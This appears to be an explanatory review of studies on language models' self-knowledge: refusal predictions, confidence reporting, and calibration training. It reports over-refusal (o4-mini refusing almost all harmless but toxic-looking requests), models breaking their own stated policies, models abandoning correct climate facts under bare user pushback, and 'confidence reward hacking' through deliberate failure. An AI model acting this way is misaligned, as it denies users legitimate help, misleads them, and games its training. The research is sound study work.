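Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 kinds of potentially harmful request. The models had to choose a default, list exceptions and complete a sentence beginning "I will". Mittal then gave them actual requests in fresh contexts and scored how often their behaviour matched their stated policies. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.25, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29, GPT-4.1 0.55 and o4-mini 0.80.

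DeepSeek's stated policy was to refuse all requests for "religious proselytizing", but it complied with all ten requests in that category. For example, when asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment, it replied "Of course" and wrote one. The question about its policy may have encouraged the false claim. Mittal acknowledges that the rigid format may push models towards absolute rules, and asking for a safety policy on proselytizing may lead a model to answer as if the requests will be sinister.

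Rewording the requests also lowered the scores. Llama refused 56% of the original harmful requests but only 19% of the versions in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages, and the test had twenty times as many of these versions as originals. Llama still failed to follow its policy, since a claim to refuse all requests of some kind should cover misspelled ones, but the results show that it applied the policy unevenly rather than ignoring it altogether.

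o4-mini's high score isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge either. It also refused practically all of nearly 2,000 harmless requests that merely looked toxic, and a model that refuses almost everything will easily keep a promise to refuse. Some of the refusals weren't even its own. When the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked a request before o4-mini could respond, Mittal counted it as a refusal by the model. For 13 of the 45 categories, o4-mini gave no usable policy at all.

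### Predicting refusals one request at a time

A general policy leaves out details that may decide a particular case, so Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had models predict their responses to specific requests. The study used 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs and fraud, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, for a total of 900 prompts per model. Gondil tested GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, and Gondil checked whether it refused.

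Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model can tell the two kinds of request apart or simply leans towards one prediction. Gondil separated these with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights. The hit rate $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Sensitivity, written $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, are

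$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the model predicts refusal equally often for requests it refuses and requests it answers, and higher values mean its predictions separate the two kinds of request better. The value of $c$ is negative if the model leans towards predicting refusal, positive if it leans towards predicting an answer, and 0 if it leans neither way.

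| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Never refused | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Usually answered | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Usually refused | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Always refused | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| $d'$ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
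| $c$ | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |

Llama's $d'$ is about as high as the Claude models', but its predictions were the least accurate. Its $d'$ and $c$ together imply that it predicted about 99% of its refusals (the hit rate), but also predicted refusal in about 22% of the cases where it did not refuse (the false alarm rate). Without this bias toward predicting refusal, the same $d'$ would have given a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so about 95% of its predictions would have been right. Removing GPT-5.2's slight bias would help less, leaving its accuracy at about 88%.

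Llama's reported figures are slightly inconsistent. It wrongly predicted refusal for 31% of the requests it never refused, and these make up most of the requests it answered, so its false alarm rate must have been higher than the reported 22%. Its $d'$ would then be lower than reported, but it would still lean towards predicting refusal.

The models' confidence was useful in some cases for judging whether their predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave it to 87% of its predictions, but those were only slightly more accurate than its predictions overall (89.8% against 88.9%). Llama's most confident predictions were less accurate than its average.

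The results also depend on what counts as refusing. Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. GPT-5.2 may have meant "I will refuse some of this" when it predicted a refusal. The question didn't specify how much the model had to withhold for its response to count as a refusal.

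High accuracy on these requests doesn't require privileged access. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at the middle of five harm levels and 57% at the next level up. If models answered nearly everything at the two lowest levels and refused nearly everything at the highest, someone who predicted refusals only at the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time, without knowing anything about the particular model. Unlike Blandfort and Pawar, Gondil did not compare the models with outside predictors.

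### Requests near the boundary

All four models did worse on requests that they sometimes refused, with accuracy between 56% and 79%. Gondil sorted the requests by refusal rate, but measured that rate from only three responses per request, one to the original and one to each of two paraphrases. The rate could therefore be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so "usually answered" means one refusal in three and "usually refused" means two.

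Gondil reports that virtually no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that the models' behaviour is rarely truly ambiguous. But with three responses per request, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A request that a model refuses exactly half the time will give three matching responses in a quarter of cases and a two-to-one split in the rest. If GPT-5.2 refused 100 of the 300 requests half the time, about 75 of them would give mixed responses, which is the number that Gondil found. This is an extreme possibility, but it is consistent with the data.

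The conclusion might still be right. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an attempt to change models' refusals by adding background instructions, for example that the user runs a homework club for children or teaches adults about sex. Refusals were very stable, and the new instructions hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal. By contrast, Mittal found that dialect and misspellings turned many refusals into answers. How sharp the boundary looks may depend on what researchers change. Repeating each exact wording more times would show how much of the variation in Gondil's results came from the paraphrases and how much was random.

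The small number of responses also makes the accuracy figures less impressive. If a model answers two of three versions of a request, someone who predicts an answer every time will be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69% in the two mixed groups, so it did no better than someone who always guessed its more common response to each request. Llama did worse than this baseline in one group and matched it in the other. The Claude models each beat it, but by only about ten correct predictions.

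Knowing whether a model tends to answer or refuse still helps to predict its behaviour. GPT-5.2 answered mixed requests 67% of the time in one group but only 33% of the time in the other. It therefore seems to have had some idea of which requests it usually refused, even if it couldn't predict which wordings would lead it to refuse.

Gondil also reports that $d'$ falls by 40% to 75% near the boundary. This comparison isn't sound because the "safe" requests include no refusals, so their hit rate would be zero divided by zero and their $d'$ has no clear meaning. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models predicted less well near the boundary, although part of that fall was unavoidable if their behaviour there was random.

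To test refusals, Zeng and colleagues asked models which of three added instructions was most likely to change their response. In one example, the model always answered the original request, which was for a list of commonly abused over-the-counter supplements. It predicted that an instruction to assume the worst and refuse if any misuse was possible would have the most effect, but it still answered all five times with that instruction. With one of the other instructions, it refused once in five tries. The model wrongly expected the explicit instruction to cause a refusal, but one refusal is too little to show that the other instruction had more effect.

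### Tasks a model considers beyond it

A model may also decline a task because it can't do it. *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) tested whether models are consistent about which tasks they can and can't do. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote tasks that they could do and tasks that they couldn't. The models then received 400 of each and could either attempt a task or decline it and give a reason.

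Claude's supposedly impossible tasks included fixing an error in a function when the prompt gave only the word "ERROR". Its possible ones included a 200-word story in which every third word was an adjective, every fourth had exactly two syllables, every seventh was a compound, and no word appeared twice. Depending on the model and prompt, the two judgements agreed between 70% and 80% of the time. (The paper's abstract claims that models are unsure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time. Its results support a figure of at least 20%.)

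Even 20% is probably too high an estimate of disagreement about the boundary itself. If a model wrote a task meant to be impossible because it was illogical, and later declined it because the context made no sense, Kale and Nadadur counted a disagreement, even though the model had treated the task as impossible both times.

Agreement between a model's predictions and its behaviour doesn't show that the model was right about its abilities. The researchers counted a task as possible if the model gave a conclusive answer, whether or not the answer was good. If Claude wrote a 200-word story that broke half of its own rules, it would still count as consistent. The test therefore measures whether a model tries the tasks it said it could do, and an overconfident model can pass by trying all of them.

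The clearest inconsistency involved missing or incoherent context. Mistral Large wrote tasks that were meant to be impossible for this reason, but later declined only 17% of them for the same reason. Kale and Nadadur suggest that models fill in missing details from their training data. A model might also fail to write an impossible task, just as a model in Mancoridis and colleagues' test could fail to introduce an error. It would then be sensible for the model to attempt the task, and its earlier claim that the task was impossible would be false.

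Models tended to err in the opposite direction on ethics. They were stricter when they received a task than when they wrote it, and declined some tasks they had written as examples of acceptable requests. A user who relied on those examples would sometimes get an unexpected refusal.

### Firm verdicts on contested words

A model could pass all of these tests and still mislead users about the category. If it had one exact definition of "harmful", stated it correctly and always applied it, its self-report would be accurate, but a user might not realise that other people use the word differently and have good reasons to.

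Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this kind of problem ambiguity collapse. It happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion people would normally use to work out what the term should mean. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity, so the problem also includes how a model handles borderline cases.

When a model applies one reading of a vague term, users don't see the alternatives. A manager who asks for the most qualified candidate may get a single name, but "qualified" could mean productivity, leadership or teamwork, and a different reading might produce a different name. The manager may take the answer as a fact about the candidates when the model has made a value judgement on the manager's behalf.

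Users can also fail to notice that a case is borderline. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible contains passages that allude to such acts. A plain yes or no about the Bible would hide the reasons for doubt, so a librarian wouldn't know to check that verdict more carefully than the others.

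More consistency between models wouldn't necessarily help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as a benefit to humanity. He and colleagues saw this as a fault and proposed tighter rules or more uniform interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that several answers are defensible, and argue that full agreement could be worse because it would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

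They describe what can go wrong but don't measure how often users are misled. They also accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. A librarian with thousands of books can't read an essay about each one, but a model could give quick verdicts on the clear cases and, for a book like the Bible, explain which interpretations of "sex acts" would exclude it.

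## Experiments that change the prompt

A model that is 90% sure of an answer should give the same estimate whether it is asked for a percentage or a mark out of 20. Researchers can check this by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the surrounding text. If the model is reporting a stable inner state, its estimate should stay the same unless the new text contains evidence about the answer, such as an expert's disagreement, in which case it should change as much as the evidence justifies.

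This kind of test can mislead in both directions. A model that writes 95% every time will pass, even though that figure carries no information about its uncertainty. A report that changes with the prompt may still be accurate, because a network computes its internal state from the whole prompt, so new text can change the state as well as the report.

### Scales, words and numbers

Xiong and colleagues' early comparison found that stated confidence changed with the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied only the numbers at the ends of the confidence scale. The prompt always defined the bottom of the scale as no confidence and the top as absolute certainty. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions, and stated their confidence in each answer as a whole number.

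On the usual scale of 0 to 100, no model used more than 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it stated that.

Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so its answers with a stated confidence of 100 can't have been much more reliable than its others. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but with so many wrong answers at 100, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, even if the lower confidence values perfectly separated the remaining right and wrong answers. Averaging over the three sets of questions may explain part of the discrepancy, but the paper's figures for discrimination need some caution.

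To compare scales, Dai and Wang counted confidence above a fixed point on each scale as high. They calculated a score they call meta-$d'$ with the formula Gondil applied to refusals, $z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is now the share of right answers given with high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. On average, the models scored best on a scale of 0 to 20 and worst on 0 to 5. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's score from 1.84 to 1.92 and Gemini's from 1.42 to 1.52.

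These are small gains. If GPT-5.2 made both kinds of mistake equally often, its improvement would raise the share of right answers given high confidence from 82% to 83%. The cut-off may also explain some of the difference. A score counts as high only if it is above 90% of the scale, which means a 10 on the 0–10 scale but anything from 91 to 100 on the 0–100 scale.

Dai and Wang also raised the bottom of the scale. If 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty, a model that is 90% sure should write 96. The models' replies stayed clustered near the top. Correct rescaling would partly explain this, but the models' stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. On odd scales such as 0–73, they still favoured round numbers. Their stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect a habit of writing particular numbers. Because a minimum of 60 is not a suggested answer,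 this experiment can't show how far a model would follow a prompt that proposed a starting value.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared words with numbers as ways for a model to state its confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to use different formats on maths problems, then tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight of more general questions.

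| Format | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Whole number from 0 to 9 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Probability from 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones best, partly because three labels give many answers the same rating, but they were the worst calibrated on the general questions. A user deciding which answers to check first would do better with probabilities, but shouldn't rely on the exact numbers. Training differed between formats, so these results may not hold for a model that is only given a different instruction.

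The "confidence prior" in the title is the spread of confidence values that a model states before reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), not a value suggested in the prompt. In three small models, that spread was as lopsided as in Dai and Wang's larger ones. Fewer than 5% of the small models' replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the models stated high values for wrong answers too.

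The timing of the question can matter as well, since DeepSeek Flash became underconfident when Meyer and colleagues asked about its answers afterwards.

### Reports of sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of the imitation that Ackerman warned about. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It reported that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing.

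They therefore also asked about something with no human equivalent, the sampling temperature. The network gives each possible next token a score $x_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}.$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 2. The better one gets a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5, so higher temperatures produce more surprising text. The temperature is applied only after the network has computed its scores, and the network never receives the setting. The setting affects later scores only through the tokens already chosen, which the model reads as it continues writing.

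Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a sampling temperature when asked to estimate it, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. When told in the prompt that it had one, the model correctly answered "relatively low" at 0.5. At 1.5, it wrote slightly garbled prose and again denied having the setting. Comșa and Shanahan also had the model write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that. They count a correct judgement as minimal introspection, because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the report. They offer these exchanges as illustrations and don't measure how often the model was right.

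Song and colleagues found that models' reports of their temperature followed the words "crazy" and "factual" in the prompt. They asked for three styles of sentence (factual, crazy or unspecified) about three subjects (elephants, unicorns and murlocs, which are creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and ran each combination three times at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The subject affected the reports less than the style did, but three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature.

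The comparison with other models used only sentences written at a temperature of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Models did no better than chance at judging the temperature, whether or not they had written the sentence. Judging by style would produce this result, because each style appeared equally often at low and high temperatures. A model that always answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones would be right half the time.

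The comparison put self-reports at a slight disadvantage. Each model judged its own sentence at the temperature being tested, which could be as high as 2, while the outside judges ran at temperature 0. Randomness could therefore have made some self-reports wrong. But the same models also did no better than chance when they judged their own sentences at temperature 0.

These results undermine Comșa and Shanahan's example but provide little evidence about confidence reports. The network doesn't compute its own temperature, so it may have only clues in the text to base a report on. It does compute the probabilities of its answers, and a model could in principle use these when it states its confidence. The experiment also shows that a report can look like self-knowledge if nobody varies the wording. Classifications can be steadier under rewording, as Llama's were in Mayne and colleagues' income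 task.

A model's internal state sometimes changes along with its report. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, four open models repeated one fixed sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. Between turns, the researchers asked whether the sentence was positive or negative. For neutral sentences from film reviews, the models answered "positive" more often as the conversation went on, even when the scores were random. The readings of a probe trained to detect sentiment in the models' activations drifted in the same direction. Without the probe, the researchers could not have told whether the state had changed or only the report.

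### Advice from another model

An objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model should sometimes lose confidence after receiving one. To judge whether it loses too much confidence, researchers need to know how reliable the objector is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) therefore invented an adviser and stated its accuracy in the prompt.

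They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt described another model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it or was blank. This prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy, rather than asking it to state a number.

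The control condition hid Gemma's first answer and left the advice blank, so any change of answer came from random sampling or small differences in the prompt. The published averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of its answers in this condition, while its average confidence stayed almost the same. When the prompt showed Gemma its first answer and the advice was still blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing that answer also made it more confident, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average.

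Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's reaction to advice with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $c$ and the adviser is right with probability $r$, its confidence after a contradiction should be

$$\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)r}.$$

If an adviser with 70% accuracy contradicts a model that is 90% sure of its answer, the model should still be 79% sure. It should change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table shows how Gemma behaved when its first answer was hidden.

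| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows overreaction most clearly. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma often changed answers it had given with considerable confidence. Random changes explain some of this, but not the high figures in the other rows. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it by nearly the right amount.

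Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, so it wasn't simply obeying. A purely compliant model would switch as often for an adviser guessing at random as for an expert.

When Gemma could see its first answer, it switched after 39% of contradictions, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer made Gemma more confident in it. After adjusting for that increase, contradictions still had about twice the effect they should have, but the increase more than offset this. On average, Gemma was 9 points overconfident with the answer visible and 30 points underconfident with it hidden. An ordinary chat keeps the first answer in view, so sticking to an answer too firmly may be as much of a problem there as giving it up too easily.

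The researchers also checked whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. In a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, they sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 75% of these substituted wrong answers but only 9% of its own, so it must still have been using the question. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers. GPT-4o overreacted to contradictions too, but the researchers couldn't test o1-preview for this because its token probabilities weren't available.

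A model that accurately stated this kind of confidence would be too sure after seeing its own answer and too doubtful after being contradicted. So when stated confidence drops sharply under criticism, the self-report may accurately describe an underlying confidence that has dropped too far. The report would still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Pushback on climate facts

Users rarely tell a chatbot how often they are right. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study that included more realistic pressure. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprint of the UN's own news story, the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence.

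Every model gave up some correct answers. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, adds that roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If the changed answers explain the whole fall in accuracy, simple disagreement accounts for about 25 to 28 points of it.

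Giving way to an objection can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they object to 45 right ones and 60 wrong ones. An answer they object to has only a 43% chance of being right, so the model should doubt it. But if the model is right 99% of the time on well-established facts, and users object at the same rates, an answer they object to still has an 89% chance of being right. The model therefore shouldn't abandon its answer about the role of carbon dioxide just because a user says "I don't think that's right."

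The timing of the concessions is more damaging than the total fall in accuracy. Most came after simple disagreement, which gives a model much less reason to change its answer than a citation does. A model that can't check a citation has some reason to take it seriously, even if the researchers made it up.

The UN's account describes no control condition. A neutral request to answer again would show how many answers change without any disagreement, and Ackerman used a neutral message for this purpose in the Second Chance Game. The number of such changes might be small, since Gemma never changed an answer it could see unless an adviser contradicted it.

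The researchers challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could only fall, and models had no chance to show that they could correct their mistakes. Challenging wrong answers in the same way would better test whether models were reconsidering or merely complying. A model that reconsiders should give up its wrong answers more often than its right ones, while one that merely complies will give up both about equally often.

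## Experiments that train models to state their confidence

Researchers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Unlike rewording a prompt, this changes the network itself. Ordinary training has other aims, and the usual way of grading answers may even teach models to give confident answers when they are unsure.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" however small $p$ is, so even a random guess at someone's birthday is better than a blank. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for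 Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that they reviewed grade answers this way. They propose telling the model about a penalty for mistakes. For a chosen threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The expected score for answering is

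$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should decline, while one with an 80% chance can expect 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the same rule when they found that models barely reacted to higher penalties.

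A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how scoring models by accuracy can favour the less trustworthy one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When the instructions explained the scoring and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

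Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, telling them the scoring rules, which were equivalent to several different penalties for wrong answers. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

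The incentive argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence. Accuracy scoring ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and add "I am 10% sure" without lowering its score. This scoring gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it. The argument also depends on benchmark scores influencing what developers build. Kalai and colleagues say developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and models. Scoring affects models more directly in reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

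### GPT-3 learns to state a number

Researchers began training models to state their confidence before chatbots were widely used. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest GPT-3 model to do this on arithmetic problems. Arithmetic suited their purpose because the problems that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people, so the model couldn't succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt.

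Lin and colleagues divided arithmetic problems into types, such as additions with a given number of digits, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. They then trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with its accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, every answer of that type was labelled 30%, including the right ones. They acknowledge that this could attach low confidence to an easy case like $10 \times 10 = 100$, because most multiplications of two-digit numbers are hard for GPT-3. The training therefore gave GPT-3 practice at judging types of question, but no direct practice at spotting individual mistakes.

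The training problems used addition and subtraction. One test set contained questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3 was much better at these, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training problems, so it had to state higher confidence to stay calibrated. Its confidence rose somewhat but was still too low. Its Brier score was 0.220, much better than the 0.341 it would have got by always stating the one confidence level that worked best in training.

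On multiplication and division, however, GPT-3's Brier score was 0.155, no better than the fixed value's 0.153, and its average calibration error was larger, at 19 percentage points compared with 8.5. Difficulty shifted less here, which made the fixed value harder to beat.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had learned only simple signs of difficulty. They compared it with a formula based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. GPT-3 clearly beat the formula on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177), but barely beat it on questions with several answers (0.290 against 0.297). GPT-3's scores here differ from those in the main results. The model had learned something beyond those three features, though it might still have been judging the question rather than its own answer.

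### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration worsened during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This result concerns token probabilities, and Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence can behave differently.

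Pretraining, the first stage of training, helps explain the good match. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text and receives a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a model that gives 90% to continuations that turn out right only 70% of the time can reduce its average penalty by lowering those probabilities. Training on people's preferences does not have this built-in correction.

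*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first had only been pretrained, and the second had also been trained to imitate example responses, which uses the same kind of penalty. The third had then been through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. The measure groups answers by meaning, so it is closer to sample agreement than to the probability of one wording. The comparison covers only one family of small models, so it can't show that preference training always has this effect.

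### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence $q$. They kept the usual reward for a right answer but subtracted a Brier penalty. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

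Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same algebra that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (p-q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The average reward is greatest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability of being right $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. At $p = 0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 95% earns about 0.24. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

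The reward for a right answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. It could do better by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards invite it. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by $k$, an honest answer earns

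$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, deliberate failure pays on every question the model has less than an even chance of answering. With $k$ at 1 or below, it never pays. Damani and colleagues found no clear case of such hacking in their experiments, but Tan and colleagues did find models failing selectively on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.

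Damani and colleagues' reward also has a close connection to the exam with penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales that exam so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining $2t-1$. The model should still answer only when $p$ exceeds $t$. Now suppose the model states $q$ once and answers at every threshold up to $q$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is

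$$q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad \text{if right},$$

$$-q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -q^2 \quad \text{if wrong}.$$

These are the rewards in Damani and colleagues' scheme. Users with very different tolerances for error can therefore use the same accurate confidence score, each applying a different threshold to it.

### Results of the new reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so some questions were much harder to answer. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets. For comparison, they also trained Qwen with the ordinary reward, and trained a second copy to judge that model's answers.

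| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, second model judges | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward seems to have taught the model to claim certainty every time. On HotpotQA, where accuracy was 63.0%, a model that always states 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which match the published figures. The same holds on the other datasets, where accuracy was 53.9% and ECE was 0.46. ECE on HotpotQA fell during ordinary training, but only because the model answered more questions correctly.

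The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It was less effective at getting the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by always stating 62.1%. On unfamiliar datasets, calibration improved, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. In a separate experiment on maths, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with ordinary training.

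Damani and colleagues also compared several of the model's answers to the same question. If the model gives two contradictory answers and states 80% confidence in each, at least one figure must be too high. The new reward made such conflicts less common.

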